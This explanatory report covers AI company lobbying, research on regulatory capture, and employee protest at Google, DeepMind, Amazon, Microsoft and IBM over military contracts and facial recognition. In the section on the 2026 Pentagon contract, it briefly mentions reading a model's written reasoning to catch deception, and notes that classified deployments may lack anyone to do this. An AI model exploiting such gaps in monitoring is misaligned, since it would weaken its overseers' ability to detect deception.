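# AI Companies, Regulation and Employee Dissent

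## What AI companies want from the law, and how their employees can object

AI companies help shape the laws that govern them by asking legislators for some rules and fighting others. They also sometimes announce limits of their own that no law requires. Their employees often disagree with them, and since 2018 staff at several of these companies have signed open letters, resigned, spoken to the press and asked governments to restrain their employers. Most of the disputes involve frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This section also covers Amazon, Microsoft and IBM because they sold or developed AI that police forces could use.

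Whether a company wants a rule is a separate question from whether its staff can change its position. A company may do what its staff ask without accepting any limit that protects people's rights or safety. This section starts with what the rules are.

### The kinds of rule

A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal information such as the results of the safety tests it ran on a model before release. An audit rule requires a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the company's safety practices, much as an accountant checks its books. Licensing goes further, since the company may not release the product until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system, calls it "approval regulation". The familiar example is a new medicine, which the manufacturer cannot sell until a drug regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe.

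Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a user dies, they determine whether the family can recover damages from the developer. A liability safe harbour protects a firm from lawsuits if it meets conditions set by the legislature, such as publishing a safety plan. A use ban forbids using AI for a particular purpose, however well the system works. For example, it might bar police from scanning a crowd with live face recognition. Preemption determines which level of government makes the rules. If Congress set a single national duty to report AI accidents and barred the states from adding to it, a stricter Californian duty would no longer apply.

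Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. The difference between a promise and a law matters in large part because a company can withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

### Why a company may want a rule

The most obvious reason for an AI company to want regulation is competition. A developer that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities loses those months to any rival that skips the tests, and a law that requires every developer to test removes that disadvantage. Companies also run much less antitrust risk if they hold back a product because a statute requires it. If several competitors agreed to do so on their own, antitrust authorities could treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade.

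Trust also has commercial value. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. A hospital or bank that cannot inspect a model itself may be more willing to buy it if someone with legal powers has inspected it.

Then there is the number of legislatures. Fifty American states can each write an AI law, and a company would rather comply with one. When the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan in February 2025, preemption of state laws was among the themes on which, according to Just Security, a legal and policy publication, the submissions converged. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the 10,068 published responses closely and sorted the full set with a language model. Industry, they found, generally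 wanted light regulation and preemption, while civil society groups asked for accountability and protection from harm. The companies did not speak with one voice. Older suppliers of business software tended to present themselves as advocates of responsible AI, frontier developers and internet platforms pressed for speed, and Anthropic was a notable exception in arguing for safety. (The sorting was rough. In a trial, two language models agreed on a respondent's outlook about 85% of the time.)

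Support for preemption is weak evidence that a company wants regulation. A federal law that overrides state laws may impose a serious duty in their place, but if it replaces them with nothing, it is deregulation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI asked for preemption that year as part of a case for lighter rules.

### A worked example with two firms

Suppose that firms A and B are about to release competing models, and each can either run a safety test first or skip it. In this invented example, the market is worth 20 in profit. If the firms release together, they take 10 each. If only one tests, the other releases first and takes 15, leaving 5 for the firm that tested. The test costs 1. Skipping it raises the chance of an accident, which would hurt both firms because frightened customers do not distinguish carefully between AI companies. The expected loss from accidents to each firm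 is 4 if both skip the test, 2 if one skips it, and nothing if both test.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 2, B gets 13 |
| **A skips** | A gets 13, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B tests, A earns 13 by skipping and 9 by testing. If B skips, A earns 6 by skipping and 2 by testing. So A skips whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they earn 6 each when they could have earned 9. Exchanging promises does not help much, since a firm gains 4 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own. A law that fines firms more than 4 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, and leaves each firm 3 better off than it was without the law. A company can therefore refuse to test alone and lobby for a law that compels it to test without contradicting itself.

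Game theorists have found the same pattern in more detailed models. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) draws on a model of a race in which developers choose at every step whether to take safety precautions, and the risk of disaster grows with the number of precautions the winner skipped. Under some conditions, developers would do better as a group if they all took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them.

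The result depends on the numbers, and much real disagreement is about them. If the expected loss when both firms skip testing falls from 4 to 0.5, each firm earns 9.5 when both skip and 9 when both test, so neither wants the law. A company that thinks its models are fairly safe will therefore oppose a rule that a more worried competitor supports. The table also leaves out harm to outsiders. If an accident also did 50 worth of damage to the public, the firms' payoffs would not change, so a rule strict enough to satisfy both companies may still be too weak for everybody else. Finally, the table assumes that the firms are the same size. A test that costs 1 is a minor expense for a firm earning 10 but would put a start-up that hoped to earn 0.8 out of business. This gives larger firms a less respectable reason to support the law, which is that it removes smaller competitors.

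### Why companies resist

Tests require staff and computing time, and under a licensing system firms must also wait for the regulator. *Certified Safe* treats reducing this overhead as a shared interest of regulators and firms, with firms wanting to bring products to market sooner and more cheaply. Google objected to the principle, saying in its 2025 submission that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*).

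Lawsuits worry AI companies because a developer with hundreds of millions of users has no obvious way to budget for jury verdicts, as it can for an audit. Disclosure can add to the legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer will compare what the company published with what it did.

The fear of falling behind is the two-firm problem with a rival the law does not reach. If A and B must test and a Chinese competitor need not, both are in the position of the firm that tests alone. OpenAI's 2025 submission warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes that line and attacks the reasoning behind it, which needs three premises: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that safety rules slow development, and that the speed makes a country safer on balance. Abiri challenges the first premise by noting that the measured gap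 between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a fair point about how long leads last, but a narrow gap also makes a company afraid of a three-month delay, so the figure is unlikely to persuade an executive who already has that fear. The second premise seems more vulnerable, at least for rules such as disclosure that cause little delay.

### Regulatory capture

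When a company asks for regulation, critics often allege regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In the classic version, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules, especially licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect capture in AI particularly: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources, so officials seek expertise from the firms they mean to regulate.

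Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more widely, as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence. Both weak and strict rules can count. The term "the public interest" is awkward because their interviewees proposed fourteen different goals for it.

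They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them American, and asked which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies pursue them. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers see as the problem and the available remedies. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the influence of industry money and computing power on academic research, and nine the selective release of information. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Their main worry was the reverse of Stigler's, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

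The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought that some firms sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to codify what they already do, so that they spend nothing more and their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues spoke to nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models, so these are outsiders' accounts of the companies' motives, and they predate any enforcement of the laws in question. The interviews are good evidence of the channels that close observers saw, but weaker evidence of what executives intended.

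The interviewees reported that companies try to set the agenda by pushing for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the general-purpose models underneath. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model of a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. In this model, a weak safety standard on the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no standard at all, whereas suitable standards on both firms act as a commitment device and improve both safety and performance.

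Safety work can become an argument against oversight. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) draw on company documents to show that developers present their evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but describe the science of evaluation as "nascent" when they face the prospect of a binding law. OpenAI used the word in 2023 to urge governments to invest in better evaluations, and Anthropic said in 2024, of a Californian bill, that the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge object to using this premise to keep rules voluntary. They do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that the companies are insincere, and the premise may well be true. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that if the evidence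 is thin, the first laws should be designed to produce more of it. They recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also asked for more research before anyone acted. A company that calls the science immature has a much stronger case if it also supports mandatory disclosure than if it opposes it.

American agencies generally publish proposed rules and must consider the public's comments on them. The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It looked for signs of "information capture", in which firms overwhelm officials with technical material, and found little evidence of it in the comments alone. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and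 universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Businesses relied heavily on websites. They were not unusual in citing their own work, since 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citation.

This fits poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, as Tran and colleagues remark. It does not show that business comments fail, since nobody has yet linked the citations to what the agencies decided. Companies may also do their persuading elsewhere. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms, with "regulation stifles innovation" the most common justification. Those totals need careful reading, because the researchers chose 25 of the articles for dealing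 with capture, and the two coders had no label in common on 35 of the 100 before discussion. The study is a useful catalogue of arguments and tactics, but as Birhane and colleagues accept, it does not measure how much capture there is.

Opponents of regulation also use the concept of regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because it could be captured. Investors and officials have accused companies that ask for rules of attempting capture, and did so again in 2026 when the heads of several laboratories backed a slowdown. Whichever side makes the accusation needs to show that the outcome harms the public and how industry brought it about.

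### Voice and exit

Employees know what their company is doing and may not like it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Members can use "voice", by complaining and trying to change it, or "exit", by leaving. For an AI researcher, voice can mean asking a question at a staff meeting, signing a petition or writing an open letter. It also includes whistleblowing, in which an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the board or the public. A researcher who resigns and publishes an explanation uses both exit and voice.

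Exit and voice interact. Managers listen more to employees who could leave, but where leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem tend to go first, and those who remain are less inclined to complain. Employees who leave an AI company can also start a competitor, which Hirschman's unhappy customers seldom did. Former OpenAI employees did so when they founded Anthropic in 2021, and the added competition has implications for the table above.

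AI staff have leverage primarily because they are hard to replace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of activism and attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from high demand for a small supply of talent. After the researcher Timnit Gebru's disputed exit from Google in 2020, Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker made a similar case for unions in an article that *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises. Neither the shared culture nor the bargaining power is permanent, because a company can hire people who share its management's outlook and the supply of engineers can grow. Belfield called the prospects for further activism uncertain.

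Employees can also draw on inside knowledge. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, who study activism by technology workers, describe three grounds on which these workers claim a say over AI: the systems affect them, they made the systems, and they know at close hand how the systems behave. They also divide the reporting of a harm into steps. Someone identifies the harm, someone with authority decides whether it counts, and the organisation responds. Employees are well placed to identify a harm but usually have no say in the decision, which is why so much dissent is addressed to outsiders.

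But employees also have strong reasons to keep quiet. AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in shares or options that vest over several years. A researcher who resigns with $2 million of unvested stock loses it, and while she stays, a rule that lowers the company's value lowers her wealth. Confidentiality agreements stop her from describing what worries her. Some contracts also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

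Her job is not secure either, because in most of the United States an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is much less clear how far it covers objections to what a customer does with the product. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking. *Certified Safe* argues for extra protections and rewards for whistleblowers at frontier developers, because AI may pose dangers that no law yet prohibits.

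### How to tell whether dissent had an effect

If 3,000 employees sign a letter against a contract and the company drops the contract a month later, the sequence alone does not show how much the letter achieved. That depends partly on what exactly the company would have to give up, whether the limit on the company would be a promise or a law, and whom it would protect. A company gives up little by pledging to stop selling a product that hardly anyone was buying. The letter's effect also depends on what the staff did and when. Three thousand signatures represent three-quarters of a workforce of 4,000 but only 3% of a workforce of 100,000, and a letter that arrives after the board has decided cannot have caused the decision.

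The company's later actions have to be judged separately from its announcements, since it may let one contract lapse and bid for a similar one under another name. The hardest step is to identify what else could explain the change, such as a bill about to pass, a lawsuit, a large customer's complaint, bad press, a new chief executive, or work that was losing money. If a rival whose staff said nothing made the same change in the same week, the petition probably mattered less than something both companies faced. Executives' explanations deserve only some weight, since executives may want to flatter their staff or discourage the next letter.

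It also matters whether the result lasted. A company can reverse a voluntary limit once the employees who fought for it have left or the market has grown. The reversal may come six or seven years later, long after most people have counted the episode as a victory for the staff.

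## Google and military AI, from Project Maven to the end of its weapons pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and the company let it lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The episode became the standard example of technology workers changing their employer's policy. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees had asked it to refuse.

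### Project Maven and the 2018 letter

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to video from surveillance drones, which record far more than analysts can watch. Google's software flagged images in the footage for a person to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). For example, it might mark a truck on a road, and an analyst would decide whether the truck mattered. The software did not fire weapons, but the military could use what the analysts found to plan drone strikes, and many Google employees did not want to contribute to that.

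Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The Washington Times (2018) reported that the letter demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". In a passage that Common Dreams (2018) reproduced, the signers answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work by saying that this made the contract no less risky for Google, which had a direct reach into the lives of billions of users.

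Management defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, spoke in favor of it at a companywide meeting, and the company called the work "non-offensive". A spokesman said most of those who signed did so before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to the New York Times report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*.

Gizmodo counted more than a dozen resignations in May, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens". Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit* quoted one employee who no longer felt able to recommend the company to others and saw no reason to stay. More than 200 academics signed a letter supporting the staff. Around the beginning of June, Google said it would not renew the contract. The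 staff had asked Google to cancel it, but Google did not, so the work could continue until the contract expired in 2019.

### What the AI Principles ruled out

On 7 June 2018, a few days later, Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
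- weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported.

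The pledge was much narrower than a ban on "warfare technology", and might not have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels objects in drone video is to gather intelligence, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between the label and a missile strike. The surveillance clause named no treaty or court, so Google itself would decide which norms counted as internationally accepted.

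The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Google's weapons pledge did not stop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection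 and object tracking. Because Google may not refuse service to a ministry, it has little means of limiting what the ministry does with those tools. The pledge restrained what Google set out to build much more than how customers used its generally available products.

### How much the staff won in 2018

The timing supports the usual view that pressure from staff made Google drop Maven. Google was defending the project in April and had given it up by June. Microsoft and Amazon kept working for the Pentagon, so Google was probably not responding to an industry-wide change.

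But Google gave up very little money. According to press reports at the time, it told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, while its parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $100 billion a year. Emails leaked to The Intercept showed managers hoping for as much as $250 million a year, but even that would have been about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's revenue.

Press attention clearly mattered too, but it was partly a result of employee dissent, because reporters got much of the story from employees. Pressure from the hiring market was also tied to the dissent. Machine-learning researchers were scarce in 2018, and the academics who signed the letter of support taught the people Google hoped to recruit. Belfield's explanation that AI activism works through the scarcity of talent fits the case well.

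The employees probably did cause Google to leave Maven, at a time when the company had little to lose by agreeing with them. The project continued with other contractors, and Palantir became a leading supplier. The employees also did not get the policy they had asked for. Their most lasting effect may have been on Google's reputation at the Pentagon, where some officials were still reluctant to rely on the company in March 2026 because it had left the project eight years earlier.

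### The exclusions disappear

Google replaced the principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. The new text no longer listed applications that Google would not pursue. It included human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and a general test that a project's likely benefits should substantially exceed its foreseeable risks. Google cited international competition as its reason, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

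Human Rights Watch objected that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions, and said the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of the company's American staff, complained that Google had not consulted its employees or the public. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, also criticised the change.

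Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner argues that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case on its merits is not a principle. Hassabis was partly right, because the 2018 version also weighed benefits against harms, but its exclusions applied however large the benefits were. By March 2025, an engineer who found that a project was a weapon could no longer cite a rule against it, as one could have in 2024, and could only argue that the benefits were too small.

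### The letter to Jeff Dean

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. They wanted no surveillance of American citizens through Gemini and no autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Some Google staff also signed a joint letter with OpenAI employees.

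Turner, who organised the letter to Dean and puts the final count at about 250, had decided against a mass protest. He reasoned that Google would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it depended heavily on a few people who were very hard to replace. Dean was one of them, and he had also publicly pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

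In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google employees added to officials' worry that Google might back out of a deal again. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract that would forbid untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence. It also proposed a review body under the chief scientist to advise on contracts. Management could overrule this body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose when it did. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated the plan. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

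On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. The signers included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*. Hours after the letter appeared, The Information reported that Google had signed the deal. The two sides had very likely already settled the terms, so the letter is unlikely to have had much influence on them.

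Turner gives the fullest inside account of these months, but he was a disappointed participant. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have pushed harder in private and lost.

### What the 2026 contract allows

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* repeats parts of the agreement quoted by The Information. The two sides agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

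The word "should" makes a large difference here. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. On Bullock's reading, if a safeguard inside Gemini blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove the safeguard. OpenAI says that it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). (OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so the comparison may flatter it.)

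"Lawful" also covers more than one might expect. American agencies may buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases from brokers, and legal experts told Nolan that the agencies may then analyse it with AI. An agency could therefore build detailed profiles of millions of citizens without breaking the law or the contract.

Google would have trouble detecting even a forbidden use. A spokesperson described the arrangement as "API access", meaning that the customer sends requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. Turner suspects that the model actually runs on servers inside a sealed government network, where Google cannot see the requests. Developers hope to catch a deceptive model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but Turner adds that by default a classified site would have nobody trained to do this.

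Management did not announce the contract to staff, and many had not heard of it a week later. In a memo, Google told employees that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google supports work on logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). The company also said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

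There is some evidence that the commitment affects what Google does. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Such a review can stop a product whose military use is obvious from its description, but not a general-purpose model, because Google does not know beforehand what the Pentagon will ask the model to do.

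### The case for military work

Defenders of Google's contracts argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody outside Alphabet can remove its executives. On this view, the clause that denies Google a veto is a merit of the contract.

Defenders also argue that military AI can save lives. Robert Work, who set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, answered the protesters in 2018 that the same technology could protect soldiers and allies. Better image analysis might also help a drone crew recognise that a vehicle is carrying a family. Hassabis argues that Google needs to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. He has also defended having a say in decisions over having a formal governance board, which he thought would probably fail to do the right thing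 in a crisis. And if Google refuses, the Pentagon can turn to a less cautious supplier. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms.

Turner replies that Google can help a democracy defend itself without agreeing to everything its government asks for, and that missile defence does not require a contract that also leaves room for mass profiling. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks a refusal by a company of Google's size would have encouraged others to resist, which is possible but speculative.

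The argument from democracy has force where legislators have considered a use and permitted it, but much less where a use is lawful only because Congress has never dealt with it, as with the AI analysis of data from brokers. In that case the company's terms may be the only limit, and Google's terms do not bind the customer.

### Why protest achieved less in 2026

Fewer people protested in 2026 than in 2018. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and 4,000 of them, nearly one in twenty, signed the letter that year. By 2026 it had around 190,000, and even after the new letter to Pichai had gathered about 1,000 names, only about one employee in 190 had signed.

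Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Nolan (no relation) that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. She said that layoffs across the industry had made employees more cautious, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. Because the negotiations were secret, most staff had nothing definite to oppose until Google had signed.

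The effect of the hiring market is harder to judge, because leading AI researchers were, if anything, more valuable than in 2018. Several of Google's had recently left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). But a researcher who moves to OpenAI for a better model or more money puts no pressure on Google over its Pentagon contract, particularly when OpenAI has a similar one. Those who resigned over the deal left after Google had signed it. They included Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who said that management had lost its moral compass. Dean left in August to found a start-up and has not publicly connected his departure with the contract.

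The consequences of refusing had probably changed more than anything else. In 2018 Google could drop a small contract without expecting punishment. By 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting similar terms, and Google had a large government business to protect. The 2018 letter had dismissed the fact that other firms took military work, but by 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted comparable terms, so Google would have stood out by refusing. A protest as large as the one in 2018 might well have failed under these circumstances.

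### The union at DeepMind

Some employees turned to unionising, which does not depend on persuading executives. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's British offices voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to bargain for staff. Only union members took part, and DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that its staff as a whole had not voted. Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) that on 20 May the company declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

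The campaign gained publicity in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after the April deal became public. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with those of researchers who quit over fears of a future AI catastrophe. Liguori also published the clause in her employment contract that barred her for life from disparaging the company. In early November, according to Breese, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This was a real concession, made within about two weeks of her resignation, but it cost Google no revenue and left both military contracts in place.

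In early December, about 1,200 London employees were preparing to vote on the union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on systems that automate killing. They believe management fears losing researchers it could not easily replace. Management replies that the union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. It has a legal basis for this, because an employer whose union wins recognition through Britain's statutory procedure has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but can refuse to discuss anything else. Even if the union wins the ballot, it will need the threat of strikes or resignations to make management discuss military contracts.

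## Facial recognition: three companies limit sales to police

In 2018, while Google was giving up a military contract, Amazon was selling police forces software that could identify people from photographs of their faces. Employees, researchers and civil rights groups asked Amazon to stop, but it refused for two years. Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for Congress to regulate the technology, which it had not done by the autumn of 2026.

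### How face matching works

Face-matching software finds the face in a picture, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The software then scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold.

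A phone compares the user's face only with the owner's. A police search compares one picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, with every photograph in a database. Lowering the threshold for the similarity score makes the search less likely to miss the right person, but it also returns more of the wrong people. The score is not the probability that the match is correct, although vendors often call it "confidence" and express it as a percentage.

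Suppose a database holds a million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. Each search will produce about 100 false matches (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). If the software finds the wanted man, he will be one of about 101 candidates, and if he isn't in the database, all the candidates will be innocent. Raising the match threshold until the error rate is one in a million reduces the false matches to about one per search, but the software will also miss more of the people police are looking for. A department that runs 500 searches a year would still get about 500 false matches.

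In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It got 28 false matches at the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon replied in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) that police should use a threshold of 99%, but it did not require them to.

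### The audits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested a simpler function, guessing whether a face is a man's or a woman's, in products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled a new collection of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final judgement of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

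The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but these averages would have misled almost any Microsoft or IBM customer with many darker-skinned women to classify. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Error rate in guessing gender | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
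|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The pattern was the same when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, whose pictures were good and whose parliament had members of many skin types. They checked this because the African parliaments' pictures were generally of lower quality, which might have explained the first results. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African pictures involved darker-skinned women.

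The three companies named in the first audit all released improved versions within about seven months. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured the earlier error rate of Amazon, which the first audit did not name, so there is no way to tell whether Amazon had improved too. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* appeared, so the audit was partly a case of an employee publicly criticising her employer's product.

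AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* disputed the second audit. It argued that guessing gender ("facial analysis") and matching identities ("facial recognition") are separate functions that use different technology, so errors in one are little evidence of errors in the other. It also said the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. In Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, accuracy at guessing gender did not differ significantly between six ethnic groups. When Amazon searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million others at the 99% threshold, it found no false matches. *Note to Press* (2019), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, also criticised reporters for confusing facial analysis with facial recognition.

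Buolamwini replied that Amazon had not published the demographic make-up of its test data, that some customers still use older versions, and that a system can be highly confident and wrong. She also noted that police can use a gender guess to narrow a search. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

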